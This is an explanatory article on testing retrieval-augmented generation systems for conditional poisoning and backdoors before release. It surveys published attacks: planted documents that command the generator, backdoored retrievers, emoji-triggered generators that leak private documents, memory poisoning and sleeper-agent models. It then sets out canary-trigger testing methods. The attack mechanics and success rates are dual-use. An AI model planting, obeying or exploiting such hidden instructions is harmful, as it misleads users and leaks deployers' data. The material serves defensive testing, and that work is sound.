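# Canary triggers and poisoning tests for retrieval-augmented generation before release

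## What is conditional retrieval behaviour, and why do ordinary tests miss it?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in which a system finds relevant passages in a store of documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. Without these passages, the model can draw only on its training data, which may be out of date and rarely includes a company's internal files. Web search engines and company help desks both use RAG.

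Anyone who can add or edit a document, or who supplies one of the models that search and read the documents, may be able to change the system's answers. The system can still answer thousands of questions correctly and go wrong only when a particular word, topic or circumstance comes up, so a developer who checks a sample of ordinary questions before release will probably notice nothing. To look for such behaviour, some developers plant harmless triggers of their own, known as canary triggers, and run controlled versions of poisoning attacks, in which somebody places a misleading document in the store.

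### A payment-policy assistant, step by step

A company's staff might ask an assistant about payment policy. The assistant's knowledge base, the store of documents it can search, holds the finance manual, the travel rules and some memos. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into passages, or chunks, an embedding model turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, and an index stores the lists. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Microsoft recommends in its RAG design guidance that a chunk ideally hold a single idea.

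An employee types "How soon do we pay a supplier invoice?" An embedding model turns the question into numbers too, and the retriever ranks the stored passages by their similarity to it. Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that rereads the best candidates and reorders them. Microsoft's *Information retrieval* guide covers the index, the type of search and the reranking strategy, and recommends experimenting to find the best searches. The system then copies the k highest-ranked passages (the top-k) into a prompt with the question, and the generator, a language model, writes the answer from that prompt.

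Some notation makes the later definitions shorter. Write D for the knowledge base, q for a query and E for the embedding model. The passages retrieved for q are

R(q; D) = the k passages d in D with the highest similarity between E(q) and E(d),

and the answer is y = G(q, R(q; D)), where G is the generator. If there is a reranker, R includes its work. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, use nearly the same two equations, with the developer's instruction prompt as one more input to the generator.

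Now suppose k is 2 and someone has slipped a false memo into the knowledge base. The similarity scores below are invented, but they show the relevant pattern.

| Passage | "How soon do we pay a supplier invoice?" | "How soon do we pay a supplier invoice at quarter-end?" |
|---|---|---|
| Finance manual: we pay supplier invoices 30 days after receipt | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Finance manual: invoices above €5,000 need two approvers | 0.71 | 0.66 |
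| False memo: at quarter-end we pay supplier invoices on the day they arrive | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Travel rules: staff claim expenses once a month | 0.42 | 0.41 |

For the plain question, the top two passages both come from the finance manual, and the assistant answers "30 days". Adding "at quarter-end" to the question moves the false memo from third place to first. The generator then receives the memo along with the genuine rule and may well tell the employee to pay at once.

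### Triggers and conditional behaviour

Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, give a formal definition of this pattern under the name trigger-based RAG poisoning. The attacker chooses a set of trigger tokens T = {t₁, …, tₘ}, where a token is a word or a piece of one and each is a common token connected with the attacker's topic. If Q is the set of all possible queries, the tokens pick out a family of trigger queries:

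Q_T = {q in Q : at least one t in T occurs in q}.

Retrieval proceeds normally unless the query is in Q_T. For a query in Q_T, the knowledge base contains an adversarial document whose embedding is close to the query's, and the retriever returns it. Let D_poi be the set of poisoned documents and D′ the knowledge base after their insertion. A companion definition counts the attack as successful on a trigger query q* when R(q*; D′) contains at least one member of D_poi. In the payment example, T contains "quarter-end", D_poi consists of the false memo, and the right-hand column of the table shows a successful attack.

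This definition is too narrow for testing. It covers only hidden conditions in the documents, with the retriever and generator untouched, but a model with altered weights can produce the same conditional behaviour over a clean knowledge base. It also ties the trigger to particular tokens in the query. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) describes earlier retriever attacks that respond to natural grammatical errors, or to any query on a selected topic. A trigger is therefore better understood as any word, topic or circumstance that switches on a hidden behaviour, and conditional behaviour as retrieval or generation that departs from normal only when a trigger is present.

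A normal retriever is designed to respond to wording, so a change in ranking is not by itself evidence of tampering. If the finance department had written a genuine memo on quarter-end payments, the retriever should rank it first for the second question and lower for the first. To test a suspect document, the tester keeps the query fixed and compares R(q; D′) with R(q; D), the result without that document. To test a suspect model, the tester keeps the documents fixed and either compares the model with a trusted one or asks the same question with and without a word that should not affect the answer.

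The literature does not define the term consistently. Tran and colleagues use "backdoor" only for attacks that a specific trigger activates, and contrast it with corpus poisoning, in which injected documents serve as misleading evidence for a target question. For a tester the difference is small, because a document aimed at one exact question is also conditional, with that question as its only trigger query.

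### The wrong passage, or the wrong use of a passage

A poisoned document can change an answer only if the retriever returns it and the generator then relies on it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) treats these as separate conditions. The retrieval condition holds when the malicious text is among the top-k passages for the target question. The generation condition holds when the model gives the attacker's answer with that text as its context. Either condition can hold without the other. Zou and colleagues point to earlier adversarial passages made of meaningless characters, which retrievers returned for all sorts of questions but which could not steer a language model towards a chosen answer.

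In conditional retrieval, the trigger changes R(q; D), so the system retrieves the wrong passage. *Backdoor in the Loop* provides an unusually pure example because nobody added or edited a document. The researchers trained retrievers to favour an existing document about Pavia Cathedral whenever a question contained the word "author". When the word was present, the document appeared in the top three in every round of searching for 99.8% to 100% of questions. Without the word, it appeared in 1.8% to 2.7% of searches. The original retrievers never returned it.

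In conditional generation, the retriever may return the correct passages, and the abnormal behaviour occurs afterwards, when the model generates the answer. If the false memo ranked in the top two for every invoice question but its wording affected the answer only when the employee mentioned quarter-end, questions with and without that mention would retrieve the same passages but get different answers. The condition can also be built into the generator. *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator with a backdoor in its weights that discloses private documents on a trigger, while the retriever operates normally.

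A tester who records only the final answers cannot tell these cases apart, and some of them don't change the answer at all. If the retriever returns the false memo but the generator follows the finance manual, the answer is still "30 days". This attack succeeds under the definition in *RAG Security and Privacy*, because a poisoned document reached the generator, but fails under the measure in *PoisonedRAG*, which counts the target questions that receive the attacker's answer. The company would presumably want to know about it either way, since a different generator could follow the memo instead.

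### Why average accuracy hides the problem

The usual test before release uses a few hundred or a few thousand ordinary questions with known answers and reports an average score. That works well against crude damage. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes that standard metrics such as accuracy can usually detect indiscriminate poisoning because it degrades the model so much. Targeted and backdoor poisoning affects only a small set of samples. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, warns in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* that a backdoor may leave a model's behaviour unchanged until its trigger appears, which may make the change "hard to test for and detect". Both sources mainly address tampering during training, but the reasoning also applies to a poisoned document that only a few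 queries retrieve.

*Backdoor in the Loop*, published in September 2026, measures the gap in an agentic system, where a language model searches, reads the results and decides whether to search again before it answers. The researchers kept the model and documents unchanged but replaced the retriever with versions that favour low-relevance passages when a trigger is present. They used two retrievers, E5 and Contriever, and three triggers ("author", "how" and the symbol ##), with a separately trained retriever for each trigger. They then asked 1,000 questions from each of two public datasets: HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

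On clean questions, the compromised retrievers' F1 differed from the original's by at most 1.92 points, and that largest difference was an improvement. Inserting the trigger lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points from the same retriever's clean score. The largest fall came from E5 on HotpotQA with the trigger "how". On clean questions, the original retriever scored 55.51 and the compromised one 55.85, but the compromised one scored 24.97 with the trigger. A developer choosing between the two on clean F1 alone would have picked the compromised one.

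Even those small changes are visible only to someone who can compare against the original retriever. A developer who downloads a compromised retriever from a public repository usually has one score and no baseline. Sampling error makes small changes even harder to detect. On 1,000 questions, a system that gets 43% exactly right has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a difference of one or two points between separate test runs would not make anyone suspicious.

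These results come from two retrievers and public question sets, and the size of the fall will differ elsewhere. In every inserted-trigger setting, the fall was larger on HotpotQA than on TriviaQA. The gap also appears without an inserted trigger. On 90 unmodified questions that already contained the word "author", F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower than with the original retrievers on the same questions.

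It might seem that a trigger as common as "author" would give itself away in an ordinary test. It mostly does not, because of how averages work. If a share p of test questions carries the trigger, then

average F1 = clean F1 − p × (clean F1 − triggered F1).

In one set of 1,000 TriviaQA questions from the study, eight naturally contained the trigger, "author", so p is 0.008. On TriviaQA questions that naturally contained it, the compromised E5 retriever scored 15.8 points below the original. A loss of that size on eight questions in 1,000 lowers the overall average by about 0.13 points. Even with the study's largest gap, 34.7 points, about 5.5% of the test questions would need to contain the trigger to lower the average by 1.92 points.

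### How a rare trigger drops out of the test set

With a rarer trigger the test may contain no affected question at all. Suppose that 1 query in 10,000 carries the trigger and that the developer draws 500 test queries at random from the same stream. The probability that the test set contains at least one triggered query is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^500 ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. In the other 95% of cases the test yields no information about the triggered behaviour, however carefully the developer grades the answers. A larger sample helps only slowly. It takes roughly 30,000 random queries to reach a 95% chance of including one with the trigger. If the assistant is right nine times in ten, the graders of those 30,000 answers will also find about 3,000 ordinary mistakes, and the one that matters looks like the rest.

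If 1 in 10,000 queries contains the trigger, a released assistant that handles 2,000 queries a day would receive it every five days on average. That frequency covers only accidental use. An attacker who can query the assistant can type the trigger at will, so its frequency in past queries is weak evidence of how often it will appear after release.

Published research has a related gap. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate attacks on a fixed set of known queries from attacks that aim to affect unknown future queries or records the attacker discovers along the way. The broader kind accounts for 31 of the 64 attack papers they reviewed, but only 2 of the 56 defence papers and 1 of the 15 evaluation papers. A fixed list of questions is easy to score and repeat, but it would reveal the payment assistant's conditional behaviour only if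 it included the words "at quarter-end", which nobody would have a particular reason to add.

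## Where can the hidden condition sit?

In the payment example, the hidden condition is in a document, a false memo written to rank highly when an employee mentions quarter-end. An attacker could also produce the same wrong answer by tampering with the retriever or the generator. Each route requires a different kind of access and leaves different evidence, so a tester has to vary and record more than the questions.

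Most published attacks go through the documents. In their survey of secure RAG, Xu and colleagues class 42 of the 64 attack papers as mainly poisoning stored knowledge and only 5 as mainly manipulating retrieval. These counts probably understate the work on retrievers, because they sort each attack by where it first intervenes, and their poisoning group includes at least one attack that retrains the retriever.

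### Documents

To plant a document, an attacker often needs little more than a way to add text to the knowledge base. Zou and colleagues give examples of attackers who edit Wikipedia, publish fake news for a system that indexes the web, or add a file to a company's private store as an insider. The attacker they study cannot read the other documents or query the generator, and in the harder of their two settings has no access to the retriever either.

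The attacker picks a question and a false answer to it, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook". Each planted text has one part meant to meet the retrieval condition and another meant to meet the generation condition. The researchers tested this on Natural Questions, a public question set, with a knowledge base of 2,681,468 clean texts. They planted five texts per question, fewer than two for every million clean texts, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions, even in the harder setting.

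A tester who happens to ask the target question will see the planted texts in the retrieval log. To confirm that they caused the answer, testers usually remove a suspect document and ask again. But when five texts make the same false claim, the answer may well stay the same after one is removed. It is safer to remove everything from the same source or upload at once.

*Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) widened the condition from one question to any question that contains a chosen phrase, such as "LeBron James". The attacker plants a single document. The intended target is an assistant that searches the files on a person's own computer, where a spam email or a malicious download could deliver the document.

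The researchers worded the document so that its embedding was close to questions containing the phrase and far from the same questions without it. A tester can measure that contrast directly. For a passage d, a trigger t and n test questions, the average change in similarity is

Δ(d, t) = (1/n) Σ [sim(E(qᵢ + t), E(d)) − sim(E(qᵢ), E(d))],

where qᵢ + t is the i-th question with the trigger added. For the single question in the payment example, adding "at quarter-end" raised the false memo's score by 0.25 and lowered the other three passages' scores by between 0.01 and 0.05. A genuine memo on quarter-end payments would also have a large Δ, so the number only tells the tester which passages to read. Chaudhari and colleagues also found that a document that merely repeated the trigger many times never reached the top-k. A tester who builds a crude test document that way could mistake its failure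 to rank for a sign that the system is safe.

The rest of the planted document contains a command for the generator and, for the more resistant models, extra text to make them more likely to obey. The study covered five objectives: refusing to answer, giving a biased opinion, producing threats or insults, disclosing the retrieved passages, and misusing an email tool. It used three datasets, three retrievers, seven generators ranging from the small Gemma-2B to GPT-4, and thirteen triggers, though not in every combination. The main experiments searched more than 8 million passages and gave the generator the top five.

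For the six brand and celebrity names used in the refusal and biased-opinion tests, the document missed the top five for at most 10.7% of questions containing the name. The generators gave the biased opinion in 80% to 96% of cases, and never without the attack. They refused 66.7% to 100% of questions under the refusal attack, but this is harder to interpret because they also refused 6.7% to 57.3% without it. With the trigger "spotify", Gemma-7B's refusals rose only from 57.3% to 66.7%. The objectives that conflict most with safety training were harder to achieve. Vicuna-7B produced insults in 52% of cases and Llama3-8B produced death threats in 28%, both only with the extra text.

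Chaudhari and colleagues also tried the attack on Chat with RTX, NVIDIA's commercial RAG application for personal computers. They knew which generator it used but not which retriever, so they prepared the document using a public retriever. When a query contained the word "Xbox", the application ranked the document first and gave a hostile answer. In a test on a collection of company emails, a query containing "credit" made it output all the retrieved text. Each demonstration used one trigger and one document, so the results show that the attack can carry over to an unfamiliar retriever but not how often it would.

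In a retrieval log, this attack appears as the same passage retrieved for otherwise unrelated questions that share a name, but not when the tester removes the name. The study's retrieval failure rate covers only questions with the trigger, so a tester should separately check whether the passage is still retrieved without it.

### Retriever weights

A condition in the retriever's weights comes from whoever trained the model or supplied its training data. Developers often download a retriever and fine-tune it, training it further on questions and passages from their own field.

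Clop and Teglia (2024), in *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, studied an attacker who supplies the retriever's fine-tuning data. Most of the question–passage pairs are legitimate, but some pair questions on a chosen topic with one planted document that contains instructions for the generator. The developer who fine-tunes on this data unknowingly trains the backdoor into the retriever. They compared this attack with planting documents without changing the retriever, using NFCorpus, a medical collection of 3,633 documents, and HotpotQA, which has more than 5 million. The table shows how often a planted document ranked first for a question on the topic.

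| Topic and collection | Planted documents only | Planted document and backdoored retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, NFCorpus | 63% | 100% |
| Alzheimer's disease, HotpotQA | 17% | 99% |
| Nutrition, NFCorpus | 14% | 97% |
| Nutrition, HotpotQA | 6% | 98% |

No single keyword appears in most nutrition questions, so it is difficult to write one document that resembles them all, but the backdoored retriever hardly depends on that resemblance. Its performance on ordinary questions also didn't reveal the backdoor. On NFCorpus, the top result was relevant for 51% or 52% of ordinary questions, compared with 52% after clean fine-tuning. The developer would have seen an improvement over the 48% measured before any fine-tuning.

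In this experiment, training changed only the half of the retriever that embeds questions. The half that embeds documents stayed fixed, so the index was identical to one built with a clean retriever. An audit of the index would not find the fault, because it appears only when someone asks a question on the topic.

The activating condition can also be a grammatical error in the question. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) trained a retriever to return an attacker's passages when the question contains such errors, as in "How soon do we pays a supplier invoice?" They introduced errors into 20% of the training pairs, in both the question and its correct passage. Each question still had its correct passage, so somebody checking the pairs would find no mismatches. The retriever learned to associate ungrammatical questions with ungrammatical passages. The researchers then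 added errors to 10,000 of the 21 million passages in the knowledge base, or 0.048%, to represent the attacker's text.

Across five question sets, at least one of these passages reached the top five for 0.3% to 1.5% of questions without errors and for 8.8% to 52.2% of questions with errors. In separate trials on one question set, a backdoor based on wrong verb forms succeeded about 20% of the time and one based on wrong prepositions about 2%, so a tester should try several kinds of mistake. The developer's training method also affects the attack's success. On the same question set, training only against hard negatives (wrong passages that closely resemble the right one) raised success with mixed errors from 12.5% to 59.9%. It also made the backdoor easier to notice, since the attacker's passages then appeared for 14.5% of questions without errors.

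In *TrojanRAG*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024) tied planted passages to particular wording without changing the generator's weights. Some triggers were rare letter combinations that an attacker would type on purpose. Others were ordinary phrasings such as "Can you tell me?", which any user might type without knowing the effect. With either kind of trigger, Vicuna gave exactly the attacker's answer to about 90% of test questions from Natural Questions, compared with 5% in a clean system.

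All three of these backdoors need the attacker's text in the knowledge base. If a developer checks every document and finds nothing wrong, the backdoor has nothing to retrieve, but it is still in the weights. A document added months later could activate it. An attacker who supplied the retriever needs only ordinary wiki editing access to add such a document.

A retriever can also return harmful results without any planted text. The result R(q; D) depends on the embedding model E as well as on the documents D. If training moves the embedding of a triggered question close to that of an existing document, that document enters the top-k even though D is unchanged. The Pavia Cathedral experiment worked this way. Even a genuine document can do harm when it is retrieved for the wrong question. Suppose the payment assistant's knowledge base keeps an old edition of the finance manual for the auditors.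 If the retriever ranks that edition higher whenever a question contains "urgent", the assistant will give out-of-date answers from an authentic source.

The agentic system in that experiment sent the user's original question along with each new search query, so a trigger in the question was present in every search round. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu and colleagues also trained retrievers to return passages that keep the model searching. At the strongest setting, triggered questions took 78% to 88% more rounds than clean ones, and answers took 80% to 126% longer. A log of final answers would not show the extra rounds or the delay, so the tester needs the number of rounds, the results of each round and the time taken.

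When an attack needs both a backdoored retriever and planted text, removing either one stops it. If deleting a suspicious passage returns the answers to normal, the passage was part of the cause, but the retriever may still be compromised. To check whether the retriever also contributed, the tester can run all four combinations (suspect or trusted retriever, with or without the passage). If the passage ranks highly under both retrievers, its wording is probably enough to get it retrieved. If it ranks highly only under the suspect retriever, that retriever's weights need investigation.

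### Generator weights

A hidden condition in the generator comes from somebody who trained the language model or an adapter, a small set of additional weights that customises the model. *RAGLeak* (Chen et al., October 2026) considers a supplier who publishes such a model or offers fine-tuning as a service. The supplier cannot access the customer's retriever or knowledge base, but can send questions to the finished assistant like any other user.

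In one attack, the trigger was an emoji at the end of the question. The researchers chose an emoji because it adds little meaning, which limits its effect on retrieval. When the emoji is present, the generator outputs the retrieved documents in a disguised form that the attacker can decode.

Chen and colleagues tested three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families. They counted an attack as successful if the recovered text overlapped sufficiently with the retrieved documents. Attacks succeeded in 91% to 100% of cases with medical conversations, 58% to 73% with company emails and 86% to 88% with computer code. The unaltered models scored 1% or less on the same measure for medical conversations and emails, but 40% to 44% for code, presumably because a good answer about code often resembles the retrieved code. The code figures therefore overstate the attack's effect. Without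 the trigger, the quality of the altered models' answers was within 0.03 of the originals' on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning on clean data did not reliably remove the backdoor, and success rates afterwards ranged from 54% to 100%.

The trigger changes the answer but leaves the retrieval log looking normal, so the tester has to give the generator the same passages with and without the candidate trigger and compare the outputs. An automatic check for copied text is not enough. In the study, such a check stopped every extraction by older backdoors that copied or paraphrased the documents, but lowered RAGLeak's success rate by at most one percentage point. A person who read the full output would probably notice that it did not answer the question, but only if the test included the trigger emoji.

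A backdoor may also have side effects when its trigger is absent. *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024) describes an earlier attack in which a generator learned to reveal retrieved text. On one medical dataset, three ordinary prompts that asked for the retrieved text without using the trigger succeeded 0.2% to 1.0% of the time with the original Gemma-2B model and 16.0% to 19.4% of the time with the backdoored one. A model that repeats retrieved text unusually often when asked is therefore worth investigating. This test requires a trusted version of the same model for comparison, and a more careful attacker might avoid the side effect.

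### Conditions outside the wording of the query

So far, every trigger has been something in the user's question. A deployed assistant usually has other inputs, and a fuller version of the earlier equation is

y = G(q, c, R(q, c; D_u)),

where c is the context (the developer's instructions, the date and the conversation so far) and D_u is the part of the knowledge base that user u may search. A condition can depend on any of these while q stays the same.

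Researchers have documented attacks on systems with retrieval that place the hidden condition in an instructional prompt or in an agent's memory. *AIP*, by Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, places it in an instructional prompt, a ready-made set of instructions that people share and reuse but rarely audit. A developer who copies such a prompt into an assistant also copies the condition, and users can activate it with harmless questions. An agent's memory is its store of notes from previous tasks. The survey by Xu and colleagues covers several attacks that plant records there to influence later retrieval, planning or actions. A test that starts every question with an empty memory would miss these attacks.

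The hidden condition could depend on the date, the user, the language or a later turn of the conversation, but this is inferred from how assistants work and from backdoors in other language models. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes "sleeper agents", language models with hidden conditional behaviour that persisted through safety training. The generator in a RAG system could have a similar condition. If the prompt includes today's date or the customer's name, training could in principle make either one a trigger.

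Some of these conditions don't even require altered weights:

- **Date.** Many search systems filter or rank documents by date. A false memo with an effective date of 31 December could stay out of the results throughout testing in October.
- **User or tenant.** A tenant is one of several customers who share a system. If each tenant can search only its own documents and a common folder, a poisoned document in one tenant's files will never appear in tests that use another tenant's account.
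- **Language.** A passage in French may rank higher for a French question than for its English translation. Long and colleagues tested their grammatical backdoor only in English, and the kinds of mistake people make differ between languages.
- **Later turn.** An employee mentions quarter-end, gets an answer, and then asks "And how soon do we pay?" If the assistant uses the earlier message to expand the search query, the retriever receives a trigger that is missing from the latest question.

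The later turn differs from the later search rounds in *Backdoor in the Loop*, which all belong to a single user question.

Testing five dates, four user groups, three languages and two positions in the conversation makes 120 combinations for each question. Twenty well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of values, such as each language with each user group, but they could miss a hidden condition that needs three particular values at once.

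### What to vary and what to log

| Place | Activating condition | What to vary in the test | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document written for one question (Zou and colleagues) | The target question, and perhaps close paraphrases | Questions and paraphrases; presence of all documents from the suspect source | Top-k passages with ranks, scores, sources and upload dates; the answer |
| Document written for a phrase (Chaudhari and colleagues) | A name or phrase in any question | The phrase, across unrelated questions; presence of the document | The same, plus passages that recur across unrelated questions |
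| Retriever weights, with planted text (Clop and Teglia; Long and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues) | A topic, grammatical errors or particular wording | Topic, grammar and phrasing; suspect and trusted retriever, each with and without the suspect text | Retriever version and training data; top-k results from both retrievers |
| Retriever weights, with existing documents only (Xu and colleagues in *Backdoor in the Loop*) | A word in the question | The word; suspect and trusted retriever over the same documents | Every search query and its results; number of rounds; time and tokens used |
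| Generator weights (Chen and colleagues) | A symbol in the question | The symbol, with the retrieved passages held fixed; suspect and trusted generator | The exact prompt, the full answer, and the model and adapter versions |
| Shared instructions or agent memory (documented in systems with retrieval) | Text in a reused prompt, or a record from an earlier task | Original and replacement instructions; full and empty memory | Prompt version and origin; memory records read and written |
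| Date, user or tenant, language, later turn (inferred) | A circumstance around the question | One circumstance at a time, then pairs, with the question's meaning held fixed | System date, account and permissions, language, full conversation, and the query that reached the retriever |

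## How does a canary trigger work, and how is one planted?

A clean test result is reassuring only if the test would have caught a problem. A canary trigger lets a developer check this by providing a case where conditional behaviour is certainly present. The developer picks a harmless condition, plants something that should respond to it, and checks whether the assistant reacts and whether the tests detect the reaction.

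### The three parts of a canary trigger

A canary trigger consists of a condition, a planted document or component, and a harmless result that the tester can observe. For the payment assistant, the condition could be a mention of the "Larkmoor office", which the company doesn't have. The planted document could be a copy of the finance manual's page on supplier invoices, plus one sentence telling the assistant to add a reference code to any answer about that office. The code is the result the tester looks for. An employee who somehow received such an answer would still see the correct payment period of 30 days, followed by some meaningless characters.

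A canary trigger can change the language of the output instead of producing a code. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models in which fixed trigger sequences made the model continue an English prompt in French or German. A change of language is easy to see and harmless, but it can have causes other than the trigger, so the study compared the triggered prompts with translation prompts and ordinary pretraining text. In an assistant whose users write in several languages, a code would be easier to interpret.

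In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) describe the closest published design, which is meant to detect whether an AI provider trains its models on documents that customers supply only for retrieval. Their canary combines a rare marker in a document, an instruction added to the question, and a distinctive pattern in the response, such as a short run of emojis. They also submit feedback that rewards the pattern when the marker is present. If the provider trains on these records, the model should come to favour the pattern whenever the marker appears. A developer testing a RAG system before release doesn't need that training step, because a planted document can affect an answer as soon as the retriever returns it.

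### Canary strings for copied and memorised text

In work on RAG security, "canary" often means a unique string that reveals copying. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes CanaryRAG, a system that uses such strings against users who try to copy a private knowledge base through repeated questions. It inserts random strings into the retrieved passages just before the generator receives them. The strings are irrelevant to any normal question, so a normal answer omits them. An answer that reproduces whole passages tends to include them, and the system stops the output when it detects one.

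Across three test assistants and two extraction attacks, attackers recovered 50% to 97% of the stored passages without a defence and 0.2% to 8.8% with CanaryRAG, which raised false alarms on at most 0.15% of ordinary queries. CanaryRAG's strings have no trigger and carry no instruction, so if one appears in the output, it shows only that the generator copied its input. The code in a canary trigger should appear only when the condition holds, and its appearance suggests that the generator followed the planted sentence.

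Other researchers put unique strings into training data and later check whether a model reproduces them or assigns them an unusually high probability. This detects memorisation in the model's weights, but knowledge-base text normally reaches the generator only through the prompt. How well the method works also depends on the kind of training. In *Behavioral Canaries*, random strings were barely better than guessing at detecting reinforcement learning on customer documents, scoring 0.54 where 0.5 is chance. The paper's behavioural canaries identified 67% of the models trained this way while wrongly flagging 10% of the others.

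The two uses can overlap by accident. If a company later fine-tunes its generator on logs from the staging system, the generator could memorize the canary's code and instruction. It might then output the code even when the index contains no planted document. Keeping canary test logs out of any training data is safer.

### The two-by-two experiment

One answer containing the code does not show that the trigger caused it, because the assistant might, for example, add the code to every answer about invoices. In the basic experiment, testers therefore ask each question four times, once for each combination of with or without the trigger and with or without the planted document. The invented counts below show how many of 50 answers contained the code.

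| | Planted page absent | Planted page present |
|---|---|---|
| Question does not mention Larkmoor | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Question mentions Larkmoor | 0 of 50 | 41 of 50 |

Write p(t, d) for the share of answers that show the result, where t is 1 if the question contains the trigger and d is 1 if the knowledge base contains the planted document. Each is otherwise 0. The conditional effect is a difference of differences:

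C = [p(1, 1) − p(1, 0)] − [p(0, 1) − p(0, 0)].

The first bracket is the planted page's effect on questions with the trigger, and the second is its effect on questions without it. Here C = (0.82 − 0) − (0.08 − 0) = 0.74, so the planted page raises the rate of coded answers by 74 percentage points more when the question mentions Larkmoor.

With a unique code, the left-hand column should be zero. The runs without the page matter more when the assistant might produce the planted result anyway. Suppose the planted sentence tells the assistant to recommend contacting the finance desk, which it sometimes does already. In another set of invented counts, it gives this advice in 3 of 50 answers with neither the trigger nor the page, 12 with the trigger alone, 5 with the page alone and 44 with both. Using only the runs with the page, a tester would calculate an effect of (44 − 5)/50 = 0.78. Including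 the runs without it gives (44 − 12)/50 − (5 − 3)/50 = 0.60. The difference of 0.18 comes from the assistant's tendency to send people to the finance desk when they mention an office it cannot find.

A system can have a small C and still be unsafe, so the tester has to read all four cells as well as C. If the code appeared in 41 answers with the trigger and 40 without it, C would be 0.02, even though the assistant followed the planted sentence about 80% of the time.

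The comparison works best with the same 50 questions in every cell, identical settings, and an empty cache and conversation history before each run. Generators' answers often vary at random, so it helps to run each question several times. When a component such as the retriever is suspect, the columns become "trusted retriever" and "suspect retriever", with the same documents under both.

If the generator reports the probability of each token, a tester can detect effects too small to show up in the wording of a few answers. *Behavioral Canaries* takes the canary pattern m and compares its probability after the same question and the same opening of an answer, with and without the marker in the document:

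s = average of [log P(m | document with marker) − log P(m | clean document)].

On one of the two datasets, s averaged about 0.08 for models trained on the documents, meaning the pattern became roughly 8% more likely. The second difference comes from comparing s between models trained with and without the documents. When the researchers ran the audit with no canaries in the training data, the scores centred on zero, as expected.

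### Handing over the document or making the retriever find it

*raginject*, an open-source Python tool, checks whether a RAG system obeys instructions hidden in documents, and it supports two ways of planting them. It is a small project, and its performance figures are self-reported. Version 0.12.0 has 52 built-in patterns. Each pairs a document containing a planted instruction with a question and one or more strings that should not appear in the answer.

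By default, the tool passes the document directly to the RAG system with the question, as if the retriever had returned it, so the developer has to add an input for these documents. This method is quick and isolates the generator's behaviour, but it doesn't test the retriever, so a document that would never rank highly in practice can still make the system fail the test. If the planted document is the only passage in the prompt, the generator may also be more likely than usual to obey it, because no genuine passage contradicts it. If a wiring mistake means the system accepts the extra input but never passes it to the generator, every attack will appear to fail.

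The other method writes the document into an index, and the system's own retriever has to find it. The developer supplies functions to add and delete a document. For each pattern, the tool adds the document, sends the question with nothing attached, looks for the document among the sources the system reports, and then deletes it. If the document is missing from the sources, the tool records an error rather than a successful defence, because the generator never received the instruction. If the system never reports its sources, the tool still judges the answers but prints a warning.

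This second method covers more of the system but can still skip the early steps. In the tool's example, the function writes text directly into the store. Real documents usually arrive through an upload page or a synchronisation job, where software converts them, cuts them into passages and perhaps screens them. To test those steps, the developer has to send the canary by the same route. Each pattern is also a single question and answer, so a trigger condition that depends on a later turn needs a separate script. For the two-by-two experiment, the tester has to add a version of the question without the trigger and run both versions with no planted document.

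The index should be a staging copy that no real user can search, and it should resemble the live one. According to the *raginject* documentation, almost any document can reach the top three or five results in a collection of a few dozen, but not in one of a few hundred thousand. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), attacks that worked well on standard datasets were clearly weaker on expanded versions. The staging index should therefore have about the same number and mix of documents as the live one, and the same passage length, embedding model, filters and k.

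### Splicing the canary into a real document

In a large index, a made-up host document often ranks below the company's real pages, and then most of the test questions don't test the generator. One solution is to hide the canary in a copy of a page that already ranks well. *raginject* can look up the top real document for a question, insert the planted instruction at the paragraph break nearest the middle, and add the altered copy to the index. The Larkmoor page is based on the same idea.

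The copy may still not rank highly, because the inserted text changes its embedding. In a collection of 3,914 pages, the project found that spliced copies reached the top four only about half the time. Adding the question to the beginning of the copy raised this to 12 out of 12, but the sample is small, and a method with a true success rate of 80% would get the same result about 7% of the time. Copying the question also assumes an attacker who knows exactly what the user will ask, so the result is a worst case for retrieval.

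The original page remains in the index, so the retriever may return both it and the altered copy. The generator is less likely to follow the planted instruction when the clean page is also in its context. If the code still appears, the system is vulnerable, but its absence is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because an attacker who could edit the original page would leave no clean version in the index. The tester can reproduce that situation in a staging index by temporarily removing the original and running the questions again.

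### Choosing the code, the questions and the controls

The code should be a string that cannot plausibly occur by accident. Xie and colleagues use random strings that form no words and do not occur in the knowledge base. Ten characters chosen at random from 32 letters and digits give about 10¹⁵ possibilities. Each planted document should have its own code, so the tester can tell which one affected an answer. Searching the knowledge base, prompts and past answers for the code is still worthwhile, because companies store many serial numbers and reference codes. The trigger needs the same search, because a genuine memo about Larkmoor would give the assistant a good reason to answer those questions differently.

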